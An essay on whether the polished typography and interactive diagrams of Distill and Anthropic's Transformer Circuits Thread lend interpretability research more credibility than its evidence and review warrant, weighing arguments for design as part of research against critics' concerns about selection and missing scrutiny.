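# Design polish and interactive presentation as signals of credibility in interpretability research

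## How Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread presented research

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internals. Training sets the network's numbers, often billions of them, with no explanation of what they mean, so researchers have to work out the meaning and find a way to show it to other people. Much of the field's best-known work reached readers through two websites: Distill, a web journal that ran from 2016 to 2021, and the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which the AI company Anthropic has published since December 2021. Both carry long articles with careful typography and custom interactive diagrams.

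People in the field disagree about what that style is worth. It may help readers follow a hard argument. It may also work as a credibility signal, which is anything readers use to judge whether a claim is reliable without checking the claim itself. Polish is the production quality of a publication, including its typography, graphics, interactivity and edited prose. It is separate from evidential quality, which is how strongly the publication's data, controls and tests support its claims, and an article can have a lot of one and little of the other.

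A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that seems to stand for one concept, such as floppy ears or the state of Texas. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons (the network's basic units) that together carry out an identifiable computation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. An attribution graph shows the features active on one prompt and their estimated influence on each other and on the output.

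### A page in Distill

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) is a good example. It combines several ways of looking inside GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The page opens with the title, a two-sentence summary in place of an abstract, the date, and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for scholarly articles. The text below runs in a single column.

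Distill's page template lets authors choose among several widths for their content. Hay Lab's *a distill-style blog post*, a demonstration page for the layout, lists the body column, a wider setting for figures that need room, the full browser window, and a "gutter" beside the text for notes and asides. Citations are small numbers that show the full reference when the reader hovers over them. McGill's *a distill-style blog post*, another demonstration page, explains that numbers keep a citation-heavy paragraph readable, and that readers lose little because they can still hover to see the details.

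The diagrams by Olah and colleagues use a photograph of a Labrador retriever as their running example. Each of the network's detectors has an icon made by feature visualization, a technique that optimizes pixels until the resulting image strongly activates a chosen part of a vision network. When the reader points at an icon, a heatmap appears over the photograph to show where that detector fired, and a legend changes to show which classes it favoured. Clicking the icon leads to the earlier detectors that fed it and the later ones it supports. The diagrams come with notebooks of code that readers can run in the browser to reproduce them. Other Distill articles use sliders. In Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a technique for speeding up training, the reader drags two sliders and watches the path of the optimization change.

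The page has about 44,000 characters of text and most resembles a conventional journal near the end. A section on trustworthiness includes the caveats that many neurons respond to a mixture of ideas, such as cats and cars, and that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable. A contributions note lists who built the interfaces, supplied the concepts, and wrote the text and code, and it credits Shan Carter with "extensive design input and polish". The page then names an acting editor and two of the three reviewers (the third was anonymous) and links to all three reviews.

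### A journal for work that journals could not carry

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, launched Distill publicly on 20 March 2017, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator. Carter and Olah (2017) argued in *Distill* that because established venues could not publish interactive graphics, much valuable work did not count as "real academic contributions".

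Olah, writing as colah (2017) on a personal blog, described the work of explaining deep learning as often feeling illegitimate, even though the blog's explanations had drawn more than two million reads and were used in university courses around the world. Olah summed up his main contribution to the field as "knowing how to draw in addition to understanding machine learning". His remedy was to treat explanation as work the field needed and to create an institution for it. A journal would also be more neutral than a blog, which tends to give its owner most of the credit for joint work.

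Distill's founders gave it the formal features of a journal. Michael Nielsen, a member of the steering committee, mentioned some of these in a launch announcement in *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017), including an ISSN (the serial number that identifies a periodical), registration with the citation service CrossRef, and listing in Google Scholar. According to Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, articles went online as soon as review finished, but the editors sorted them into monthly issues and yearly volumes to fit library systems. The first issue was Volume 1, Issue 9, so that issue numbers would match the months.

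Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, also advertised $10,000 awards for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas. Olah put $25,000 of personal money toward setting up the prize. By August 2018, the judges had received 59 submissions but had not yet made an award, partly because they had not expected lecture series many hours long (Distill, 2018).

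All this was meant to make unconventional publishing legitimate. For that, the editors wrote in the same editorial, Distill "must be perceived as a primary academic publication". They therefore adopted the usual rules against publishing the same work twice, and they took care that nobody would see a Distill article as the blog post accompanying some other paper. They also reported that the journal's 12 papers had averaged 23 citations each, which would have ranked it in the top 2% of indexed journals. They called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only hits.

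Review at Distill began informally, and the editors wrote down the rules over time. Under the mature policy, which Distill still displays, an editor first judged whether a submission seemed suitable and then brought in outside reviewers. Reviewers and authors worked in GitHub's issue tracker, and the reviews of every published article became public. Readers could continue to raise problems after publication. An acting editor from the wider community replaced any editor who had written a submission or could not be objective about it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had an acting editor because both founding editors were among its authors.

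Distill asked its reviewers to judge whether an article advanced the field's discussion, communicated outstandingly well, and had scientific integrity. Integrity meant accurate reporting, high-level descriptions that matched the actual results, and openness about weaknesses. Reviewers received a worksheet for scoring the article from 1 to 5 on its structure, its writing, the style of its diagrams and interfaces, and its readability given the difficulty of the topic. A separate section covered scientific correctness and integrity.

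Distill's own documents separated polish from evidential quality, and an article had to do well on both. The editors acknowledged that this high standard meant turning away good articles that other venues might publish. Because they insisted on sound evidence as well as polish, a reader who saw the distinctive presentation of a Distill article could usually infer that someone outside the author list had examined the science.

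### The hiatus

Distill's editors stopped taking submissions on 2 July 2021, at first for a year, and warned that the pause might become indefinite, which it did. Exhaustion among the volunteer editors was a large part of the reason. The hiatus statement (Distill, 2021) also discusses the theory that Olah and Carter had started from, in which the journal would serve as an adapter that let interactive articles and explanations earn ordinary academic credit.

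After four years, Distill's editors no longer believed that publishing unconventional work in the journal did much to make most institutions take it seriously. In their experience, the more liberal institutions took a high-quality article seriously regardless of where it appeared or how it looked, and publication in Distill didn't persuade the conservative ones. The editors also no longer thought that the lack of a venue was what held authors back. They now put more weight on the amount of work involved and on how rarely one person or team has both scientific and design skills.

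The editors were well placed to know this, and their testimony is more credible because it went against their own project's interests. It is still an impression, since they published no survey of hiring committees or funders. Their statement is also about academic credit, meaning whether a university will count an article toward a career. It doesn't address whether individual readers find a claim more believable when it appears in Distill.

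Distill's editors came to recommend self-publication for most articles. They doubted that journal-led peer review catches errors as well as people suppose, and they thought informal review by colleagues often gave authors quicker and more useful comments. They cited David Ha as a model because he and his collaborators had used the Distill template to build standalone websites for individual papers. The template was open source, and the editors invited others to use it.

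### The same style without the journal

Anthropic's interpretability team took that advice within six months. When it introduced its site, the team wrote that it would previously have submitted to Distill, but "with Distill on Hiatus" it would follow Ha's approach of simply making websites. The Transformer Circuits Thread is named after Distill's Circuits thread, a series on vision networks that ran from March 2020 to April 2021, and its home page still lists that series as the earliest entry. Of the people from Distill, Olah has been an author from the start, and Carter appears on later papers.

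*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) is the clearest example of the Transformer Circuits Thread's style. It investigates how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers. Like a Distill article, it has a short summary under the title, a block listing authors, affiliation and date, side notes, a contributions statement, and a ready-made citation at the end. But it is bigger, with 27 authors and about 142,000 characters of text, more than three times the length of Distill's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

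The centrepiece is the attribution graph. In the simplest example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had first worked out "Texas" or had memorized the answer. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, they traced which features were active and how strongly each seemed to influence the others. They then grouped related features by hand and drew a tidy diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Beside the diagram, they provide the interactive tool they use themselves, which lets readers follow paths through a much more tangled graph. They warn that the tool takes some time to learn and say that readers don't need it to follow the paper.

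The example also shows that a diagram's polish is separate from the evidence for its claims. The diagram describes a stand-in model that only approximates the real one, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses. The support comes from an intervention on the real model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be just as convincing in a plain text file, and the diagram would look just as good if the intervention had failed.

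Near the top of the article, Lindsey and colleagues say in ordinary prose that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are the successes.

### Who checks a Thread paper

Transformer Circuits Thread papers appear without an editor's approval or public reviews. They are checked in other ways, which vary considerably from paper to paper.

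The most common form of review is comments on a draft. Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people for feedback on an early version. Some work at Anthropic, but the list also includes outsiders such as Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. That is far more readers than any journal would assign, but the authors alone decided when the paper was ready. The comments are also private, so a reader of the finished article can't tell what the 35 people objected to or whether the authors changed the paper in response.

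Comments can also arrive after publication. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) said in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the site's first paper, that its articles would sometimes carry comments and replications by other researchers, an idea they took from an experiment at Distill. Both entries that follow on that page are by Olah, one of the paper's authors, and the first summarizes later research.

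The second is a correction to a diagram that understated how much the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) build on one another. The team's software library sped up certain calculations on products of matrices by changing the order of multiplication. This works for some quantities, such as the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), because tr(*AB*) = tr(*BA*). But the library applied a similar shortcut to the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size, where it does not hold. Olah explained the mistake and printed the old and new plots together, which is good practice. The error also shows that a finished diagram can reveal little about the code that produced it.

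In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper reports that a model holds a small set of internal representations that it can talk about and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. It is about 305,000 characters long and keeps the house style. The authors include the interactive table they used in their own work, which shows the words the model is disposed to say at each layer and position in the text, and they urge readers to explore it.

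Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) alongside the report, with invited responses from seven outside experts. Nanda's response includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weights model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness had inspired the research, discussed the report with the team over several rounds while it was still changing, partly because of their questions. In their first draft, they objected that the team had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing switch that marks conscious perception in the brain. Analyses added afterwards showed something like it, with the model's later layers quickly settling on one reading when the evidence is ambiguous.

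The commentators provided real, public scrutiny. In some ways it exceeds what a journal's referees usually provide, since referees seldom rerun an experiment. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication. This was also only one paper, the most ambitious of its year, and we can infer little from it about how closely the site's other work is scrutinized.

Much of the Transformer Circuits Thread's output is deliberately rough. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, lists 55 entries up to 6 July 2026. By a simple count, 19 of them are "Circuits Updates", which collect small findings, and six more are described in the feed as preliminary or informal notes. The 2026 entries range from a large study of emotion concepts to updates on a single idea, and include an interactive tool for examining attention heads.

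The June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* is typical. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a sparse autoencoder that works on the average of a whole conversational turn instead of one word fragment at a time. A judging model preferred the new features 77% of the time when the task was to describe a turn completely, but they did worse than the standard ones at picking a given turn out of ten (74% against 95%). The update has the same masthead as the major papers, but it opens with a request that readers treat the results as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper".

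### How a look could outlive the review behind it

What follows is an inference. Nobody seems to have asked readers what they take this layout to mean.

Between 2017 and 2021, someone who came across hover citations, marginal notes and elegant diagrams was usually reading refereed work. Distill listed its reviews in a few lines at the foot of the page, where they were less memorable than the design. The Transformer Circuits Thread, which had some of the same authors and took its name from a Distill series, kept the design but had no DOI at the top or list of reviews at the bottom. Readers are not good at noticing what is absent, so the trust they had formed in Distill could easily carry over to the new site without anyone intending it.

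Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread both provide citation text for other researchers to copy. The Thread's version lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal, so papers that use it cite a company's website where readers expect the name of a journal.

There are decent reasons to doubt the story. The look was never exclusive to refereed work. Ha's self-published sites used it while Distill was still running, and anyone else could have done the same. According to Distill's tutorial, the simplest article needed only one web page and one line of script to load the styling, though custom diagrams were harder to copy. The hiatus statement also raises doubts. If institutions had always judged Distill's articles one by one, perhaps the journal never gave them much standing, and the Thread had little to inherit. Readers may trust the Thread simply because they remember that earlier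 work by Olah and colleagues was good. That reputation would also be a credibility signal, but one based on past work.

Readers might trust a Thread article because of its authors' reputation or because of its design. These explanations predict different reactions if the same words and results were published under the same names as an ordinary PDF, without the original layout and interactive figures. Readers should believe the PDF about as much as the original if their trust rests on reputation, and less if it rests on design.

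## The case that visual design is part of the research

Chris Olah and several collaborators have long argued that researchers use diagrams, notation and software to think as well as to communicate, so good design helps them find things out. If they are right, the PDF comparison is wrong to assume that removing an article's layout and interactive figures leaves the research intact. It would also be a mistake to treat polish as decoration added at the end.

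### Explaining an idea can change it

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), published two days after Distill's launch, is an early statement of this view. Programmers take on technical debt when they write software quickly and leave a mess for someone to fix later. Olah and Carter argue that researchers take on a similar debt when they publish ideas without making them easy to follow. They say the field treats newcomers' struggle with badly explained material as a rite of passage, although better explanations could make it easier.

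The essay lists four kinds of debt, which Raemon quotes in full in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum. Poor exposition means nobody has explained an important idea well. Undigested ideas are still in their original rough form. Bad abstractions and notation survive because a field gets stuck with its first attempt, as when physicists call an object with extra electrons negative. Noise is the flood of papers nobody has time to sort through. A good editor could fix poor exposition, but repairing undigested ideas or bad notation is a bigger job because it changes the concepts researchers work with.

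Part of the case for visual design is that it saves readers time. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours. The same reasoning applies within a research group. Suppose 50 people each write one explanation and read the other 49. Spending an extra working day on an explanation saves the group time overall if it saves each reader ten minutes. This is a decent justification for careful typography and clear diagrams, but it has no bearing on whether the explanation is true.

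Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea, and that this can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery. They write that people are tempted to think of explanation as "a layer of polish". When researchers can't explain something well, it's often a sign that they don't understand it as well as they could. Someone who tries to draw a mechanism has to decide what the parts are and which ones connect, and may discover that they don't know.

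It seems right that failing to explain an idea suggests you don't understand it, but a clear explanation can still be wrong. Tom Henighan gives an example in a note on caloric theory in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. Scientists once held that heat was a weightless substance called caloric, which repelled itself and so spread from hot objects into cold ones. The theory was false, but it was easy to grasp and explained most of the measurements of its day, and Sadi Carnot used it to work out principles of heat engines that still hold. Henighan concludes that wrong theories can be useful, and that interpretability researchers should expect their own first theories to be wrong.

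Clarity has one indirect connection with truth. Readers can attack a claim more easily once they can follow it, so an author who makes a weak claim clear is taking a risk. Olah and Carter mention that researchers whose results are dull or impossible to reproduce might prefer to keep them obscure, though they doubt that this motive is common.

### What a single number can miss

Olah and Jermyn (2024) apply the argument to interpretability in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They think qualitative results, which researchers see and describe without reducing them to a measurement, deserve to be "first class citizens" in such a young field. They worry that researchers trained in mature fields will turn to numbers before anyone knows what to measure, though they don't object to numbers as such.

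They begin with four datasets of eleven points each, which the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. In all four, the mean of *x* is 9 and the mean of *y* is 7.50. The variances also match (11 for *x* and about 4.12 for *y*), as does the correlation, at 0.816. The best-fitting straight line for each dataset is *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*, and it accounts for 67% of the variation in *y*.

On a graph, the four look nothing alike:

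- One is an ordinary loose scatter around the line, which describes it fairly well.
- Another is a smooth curve. It peaks at 9.26 when *x* is 11 and falls to 8.10 when *x* is 14, where the line predicts 10.
- In a third, ten points lie almost exactly on a shallower line, close to *y* = 4 + 0.35*x*, and a single stray point at (13, 12.74) drags the fit upward.
- In the last, ten points share the value *x* = 8 and have an average *y* of 7.00, while the eleventh sits alone at (19, 12.50).

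The last dataset is the most alarming because a single point determines the entire trend. The best-fitting line runs through the average of the ten points at *x* = 8 and through the lone point at *x* = 19, so its slope is (12.50 − 7.00) / (19 − 8) = 0.5. If the lone point's *y* value were 1.50 instead, the slope would be −0.5, and without that point the slope would be undefined.

The 2011 DecisionStats blog post *Graphs in Statistical Analysis* reproduces the opening of Anscombe's paper. Anscombe complained that statisticians learned to see calculations as exact and graphs as rough, and to believe that "actually looking at the data is cheating". He recommended making and studying both calculations and graphs.

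Olah and Jermyn next describe a pattern in which researchers define a metric, declare that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it with great care. The resulting plots have error bars and look rigorous, but error bars only show how much a measurement varies, not whether it tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn call this a kind of cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's phrase for research that copies the outward forms of rigor.

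They also explain why mature fields can rely on summary numbers. Physicists testing general relativity against one rival theory can look for a single quantity that the two theories predict differently. A physicist in the 1800s who wondered what powers the Sun could not have found the answer by comparing existing theories, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. Interpretability researchers are closer to the position of the 1800s physicist, since they still argue about whether "feature" is the right concept. They need to look at a lot of detail to find out which hypotheses are worth testing.

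Olah and Jermyn observe that standard formats are defensible because the scientific community will accept that researchers who present their data in them are at least doing science. A plain paper full of line plots therefore also signals credibility, and readers who distrust an elegant web page can still accept a table of benchmark scores uncritically.

### Custom displays as laboratory equipment

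Line plots and tables are popular partly because everyone already knows how to make and read them. But they usually require a single number for each thing measured, and interpretability researchers often have far more. Olah and Jermyn compare them to early chemists, who needed custom glassware and often blew it themselves. Nielsen (2016) had earlier argued more broadly that a computer interface can be a "cognitive technology" like language or maps. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), another Distill article, applied the idea to interfaces that let people work directly with the representations inside machine-learning models.

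The best evidence for the glassware comparison comes from the attribution graphs described earlier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind those graphs, reports that even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. An algorithm prunes the least influential parts, but what remains often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too many for anyone to take in at once. The team built its interactive tool to deal with this. It lets researchers return to earlier steps and call up the evidence about any feature.

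The arithmetic study in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" shows what a well-chosen picture can add. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, 10,000 prompts in all, and drew a grid for each feature showing which sums activated it. Diagonal stripes meant that the feature depended on the total, and a regular lattice meant that it depended on something like the last digits. An average activation would have hidden both patterns. With these plots, the team could see that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes, some estimating the size of the answer and another computing its last digit.

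Here the design is part of the research, because the researchers had to choose what to put on each axis before they could see the result, and a different choice might have hidden it.

### The tanh penalty, and what happened next

Olah and Jermyn support their warning about metrics with an example from their own team. A sparse autoencoder is trained so that only a few features are active at a time. The usual method is to add an L1 penalty to the training objective, in proportion to how strongly each feature activates. This penalty switches off unneeded features, but it also weakens the ones that should be strongly active, a side effect called shrinkage.

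In the February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues described an attempt to fix this by replacing the L1 penalty with (*A*/*B*) tanh(*Bx*), where *x* is the feature's activation and *A* and *B* are constants. Near zero, this curve rises with slope *A*, like an L1 penalty, so it still pushes barely active features toward zero. For large *x* the curve is nearly flat, so it puts almost no pressure on strongly active features to shrink.

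The new autoencoders did better on the usual metrics, preserving more of the original model's performance for a given number of active features, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced this to features that were active far too often, in the worst cases more than 10% of the time. They couldn't fix the problem despite considerable effort, and set the method aside because it no longer seemed promising.

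Olah and Jermyn's account ends with inspection revealing a problem that the statistics had not shown. But in the August 2024 issue, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported that they no longer saw the problem, and that the frequently active features under the tanh penalty were now about as interpretable as those from rival methods. By January 2025, the tanh penalty was part of the training recipe that the team recommended to outsiders, and Ameisen and colleagues used it to train the autoencoder-like model behind their attribution graphs.

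The team's best guess is that other changes to its training setup had fixed the problem, though it did not run experiments to confirm this. Conerly, Templeton and colleagues, who described those changes in April 2024, said the work was "explicitly focused on lowering loss", meaning the error score that training tries to reduce. So the researchers probably fixed the fault by trying to improve a metric, even though an earlier set of metrics had not revealed it.

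The example still supports looking at features. The ones from February were hard to interpret, and the metrics didn't reveal the problem. Inspection exposed a fault in those particular autoencoders, but it was a poor way to decide whether the tanh penalty was worth pursuing. This lesson is more modest than the essay's, and it fits Anscombe's advice to study both kinds of output.

### When a picture can count as evidence

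Researchers who rely on what they see need a way to tell a discovery from an accident. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern that is too complex to be noise and can't have come from the measuring method or any other outside source. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what.

They compare the signal of structure to an informal version of statistical significance. A significance test starts with a particular hypothesis and measures how easily chance could produce the result. With the signal of structure, researchers notice a pattern they did not predict and reject chance because the pattern is so elaborate. Their leading example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. A lens can produce flares and distortions, but not rows of little compartments. They add that cherry-picking does no harm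 in such a case, because the cells would still have been there even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of boring specimens without reporting them.

This is a good argument that something exists, but much weaker support for an account of what that thing is or how common it is. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of Distill's Circuits thread, mentions an example from biology for a different purpose. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, even though everyone could see the cells.

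Olah and Jermyn use a picture of the weights, or connection strengths, between curve detectors to apply their test to neural networks. Curve detectors are neurons in a vision network that respond to curved edges. In the simplest case, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects one curve detector to another, and the strong positive weights trace a curve. Olah and Jermyn say people could argue over the interpretation, but that "there's clearly something there".

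In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves, and feature visualization was only one of them. They also examined which photographs activated the neurons and tested them on artificial curves. When they rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next one started. The last test is persuasive because it could easily have failed. They set a group of weights by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and got behavior much like that of the original neurons.

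Olah and Jermyn write in the essay that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work, and they think this may be one reason scientists distrust it. They also concede that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer, look highly structured but mostly reflect the structure of the original image. When several things interact, researchers have to rule out the other possible sources of a pattern before they can credit it to the network.

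That condition is hard to meet in research on language models. Researchers usually judge a feature by reading passages of text that activate it, and text has a lot of structure before any model reads it. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly described a related problem in August 2024. A feature whose strongest examples all concern flowers may respond to a description of one flower but not to a description of another, so the obvious label is wrong or too broad. They built a test in which a model reads a feature's examples and predicts which of two new sentences will activate the feature.

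In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This would make sense if the model were adding the remaining digit to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. The team reported both results and told readers to take such numerology with a grain of salt.

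Researchers can also design a display to guard against their own expectations. In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly compared features from three types of sparse autoencoder by scoring 100 of them by hand, without knowing which type each came from. They rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature followed a pattern and how complex that pattern was. Their display, which looked like a scoring sheet, left out the weakest activations because those looked different in each type and would have revealed it. They found no discernible difference between the types. The design of the display served as an experimental control, which makes this a strong example of visual design as part of the research.

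### From the working tool to the finished figure

Almost everything so far supports using visualization as a research tool. That doesn't automatically justify polishing the finished article, which is mostly what readers of the Transformer Circuits Thread see. Plain dots on plain axes are enough to show how Anscombe's four datasets differ, and anyone could show the curve detector's weights with 25 shaded squares.

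In a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, described how the team made its figures. The team first rushed to collect the experimental results and check that it believed them. It then drew the published diagrams one at a time, starting on a whiteboard and ending in code. Colleagues with long experience of data visualization had built tools to help, but Ameisen still spent "a good amount of time aligning arrows". The plainer interface, which generates its graphs automatically, took much more work than the attractive diagrams because the team does its research there. Ameisen added that outside researchers don't need "the full fancy render".

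On this account, the most polished figures came after the main discoveries. The team put its largest design effort into the messier tool, as the glassware comparison would suggest.

Deciding which features to group into a box in the finished diagrams is part of the analysis, though aligning the arrows is not. The grouping takes judgment. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one box because all that mattered for producing the acronym was that the word begins with D. They then used the boxes as the units of their experiments, suppressing a whole group at once and measuring the effect on the others.

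Leaving things out can also be an intellectual contribution. Nielsen's example is Harry Beck's map of the London Underground from the early 1930s, which gave up geographic accuracy so that passengers could see which stations connect. A complete attribution graph is as unhelpful to most readers as a geographically accurate rail map, so someone has to decide which parts of it matter.

But passengers can test Beck's map by taking a train, and most of them know that it distorts distances. Readers of an attribution diagram have less evidence for judging its accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features and found that no method covered everything they wanted to show. They left readers to judge how coherent the groups were instead of measuring it. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often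 omit parts that are necessary but boring, such as features that represent "this is a math problem".

They measured how much the automatic pruning before the drawing reduces completeness. On one acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features accounted for all the important influences in the graph. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. With 27 nodes, the score fell to 0.58. A person then selects and groups the remaining nodes, and nobody has measured the effect of that step.

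By Olah and Jermyn's standard, a diagram's tidiness isn't evidence that it is accurate. Some of its structure comes from the model, and the rest from the stand-in model, the pruning algorithm and the person who arranged the boxes, which is why the intervention mattered in the Dallas example. A reader convinced by the diagram's orderliness may be mistaking order that a person added for order in the model.

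The case for typography and finish has to rest mainly on *Research Debt*. They save readers effort, and producing them may expose a confusion that the authors had missed. Those are good reasons to polish an article, but they apply to any competent technical writing and don't give readers grounds to believe a polished article over a plain one.

### Drawing people into the field

Another argument for the finished style is that it attracts researchers. Ameisen said in the same interview that someone at a team meeting had asked how many people were there at least partly because they had read one of these papers and found it compelling. Ameisen raised a hand, then saw that everyone else had too. Ameisen argued that the mathematics is difficult but the main findings can be put simply. Many capable people would see equations and an arbitrary-looking plot and decide that the work was not for them,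 whereas an inviting article might make them wonder whether a model on their own computer does something similar.

Olah, Carter and colleagues estimated in April 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms, and that 17 of them were on Anthropic's team. In a field this small, a well-made article that persuades even a few good researchers to change direction may do more good than another month of experiments.

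The anecdote is weaker as evidence about design. Everyone in the room had joined the team, so the sample excluded people who read the same papers and were unimpressed. The question also didn't separate the effect of the presentation from that of the ideas. Most importantly, the show of hands demonstrates only that the papers are persuasive, which they could be even if their findings were wrong.

It may even be a reason for some caution. If Ameisen's account is typical, many of the Anthropic colleagues who comment on drafts of Thread papers chose their careers partly because they found this kind of article convincing. They may be excellent critics of the experiments but less likely than other readers to notice when the style makes a claim seem stronger than it is.

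## The case that presentation covers for missing scrutiny

Critics outside these teams have long suspected that people believe well-presented interpretability research more than the evidence warrants. Their strongest case is that a small group picks its best examples, presents them beautifully, publishes without independent approval and promotes the result widely. Readers then see neither the failures nor the objections a referee would have raised.

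Most of these critics object to the selection of examples, the lack of comparisons or the absence of review. Few mention visual appeal, and those few are referring to the images that research methods produce. Complaints about typography or interactive layout are very hard to find.

### Who was running Distill

In 2018, the publishing executive Kent Anderson criticized Distill in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?*, an article on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog he had founded. Anderson counted ten articles by 26 authors. Of those authors, 21 worked for Google and 12 had also been editors of the journal. Google also owned the web domain. Carter and Olah called Distill "an independent organization" in their launch post, but Anderson could find no record of a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and an adviser to ask why the journal existed, and nobody replied.

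The figure of 12 editors is misleading because it counts three people once for each article they co-wrote. By Anderson's own breakdown, Olah had co-written six articles, Carter five and Arvind Satyanarayan one, and Satyanarayan didn't become an editor until two months after his article came out. Even with this correction, the record is awkward for Distill, because one of its founding editors co-wrote six of its first ten articles.

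Anderson also correctly noted that the journal's prize was overdue, and wondered how it could work when nearly half the authors were editors. The conflict of interest was smaller than Anderson implied, because the prize was legally separate from Distill and gave no preference to Distill articles.

Anderson found Distill's public reviews on GitHub intriguing and said little about how its articles looked. He was more bothered by the trappings of a journal. Distill advertised its ISSN "as if this grants some authority", he wrote, although thousands of magazines complete the same clerical step. An ISSN is a credibility signal, but plainly designed journals have them too. A reader commenting on the article came closer to the question of design. This reader wanted companies to publish ordinary industry reports, because people expect a publication that looks like a journal to behave like one.

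Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied on downes.ca that The Scholarly Kitchen is largely an advocacy blog for publishers, and that Anderson's real problem was that people already took Distill seriously. Anderson had a professional stake in traditional publishing. But the critics worry that people took Distill more seriously than its procedures justified, so its good reputation doesn't answer them.

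In the 2021 hiatus statement, Distill's editors answered that very few people like making interactive explanations, so a fair share of the articles was bound to come from the editors. Helping other authors created another problem, because an editor might spend 50 hours improving a submission, and the authors would then offer co-authorship to the person who had to accept or reject it. The editors saw their own articles as a public good that looked corrupt because Distill was structured as a journal. They had held back several that they thought readers would value.

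This explains the pattern, but it doesn't settle whether editors' articles were reviewed less strictly. Distill adopted formal procedures for choosing acting editors only in August 2018, after Anderson's article, though it had found some acting editors through its steering committee before then. The editors cited the articles' large readership and friendly informal comments as evidence of their value, but nobody had disputed that readers liked the articles.

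### Ten predictions about an Anthropic paper

In early May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out later that month and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Casper (2024) reviewed it in *EIS XIII* the day it came out and judged that three of the ten predictions had come true.

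A question on a forecasting site, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, lists the predictions with their probabilities. The three that came true were the ones Casper thought likely:

- People would look at the text that activates a feature and find it coherent (99%).
- The researchers would turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the model change (95%).
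- They would include a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task (80%).

Casper gave the other seven between 5% and 25%. They included finding and removing a harmful behavior, detecting anomalous inputs, and fixing a bug absent from the autoencoder's training data. Most would have required the method to beat an existing one.

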